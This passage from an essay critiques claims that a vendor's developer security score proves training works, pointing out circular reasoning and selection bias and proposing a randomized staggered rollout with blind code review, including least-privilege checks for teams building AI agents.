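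Secure Code Warrior goes further in *The benefits of benchmarking security skills for developers*, claiming that the score measures "how well training is being applied on the job". In October 2024 it also used the score to assess the "security posture" of developers in industries such as finance and healthcare. Using the score as evidence that training works is circular, since developers could raise it by doing better on the platform while their software stayed the same.

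Pieter Danhieux, the company's chief executive, has linked the score to real outcomes, saying in Help Net Security's *SCW Trust Score quantifies the security posture of developer teams* that some clients reported 53% fewer vulnerabilities and fixed critical ones twice as fast. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but "some clients" may be the most successful ones, and they may have introduced better scanners or stricter reviews at the same time. A company that buys training after an unusually bad year would probably see fewer vulnerabilities the next year even if the training did nothing.

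Comparing trained and untrained developers within one company can be just as misleading, because keener developers choose to train. Suppose the developers who volunteer for a course were already more careful, introducing two flaws a year each while the others introduced four. If the course has no effect, the volunteers will still introduce half as many flaws each as the rest, and the company may credit the course.

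A company that can't train everyone at once can avoid this problem by choosing at random which teams train first and training the others six months later. Before the second group starts, reviewers who don't know which teams have trained would examine a sample of recent work from both groups. For teams that build agents, the reviewers could count the tools an agent doesn't need, the credentials that allow more than its task requires, and the high-impact actions that run without a check.
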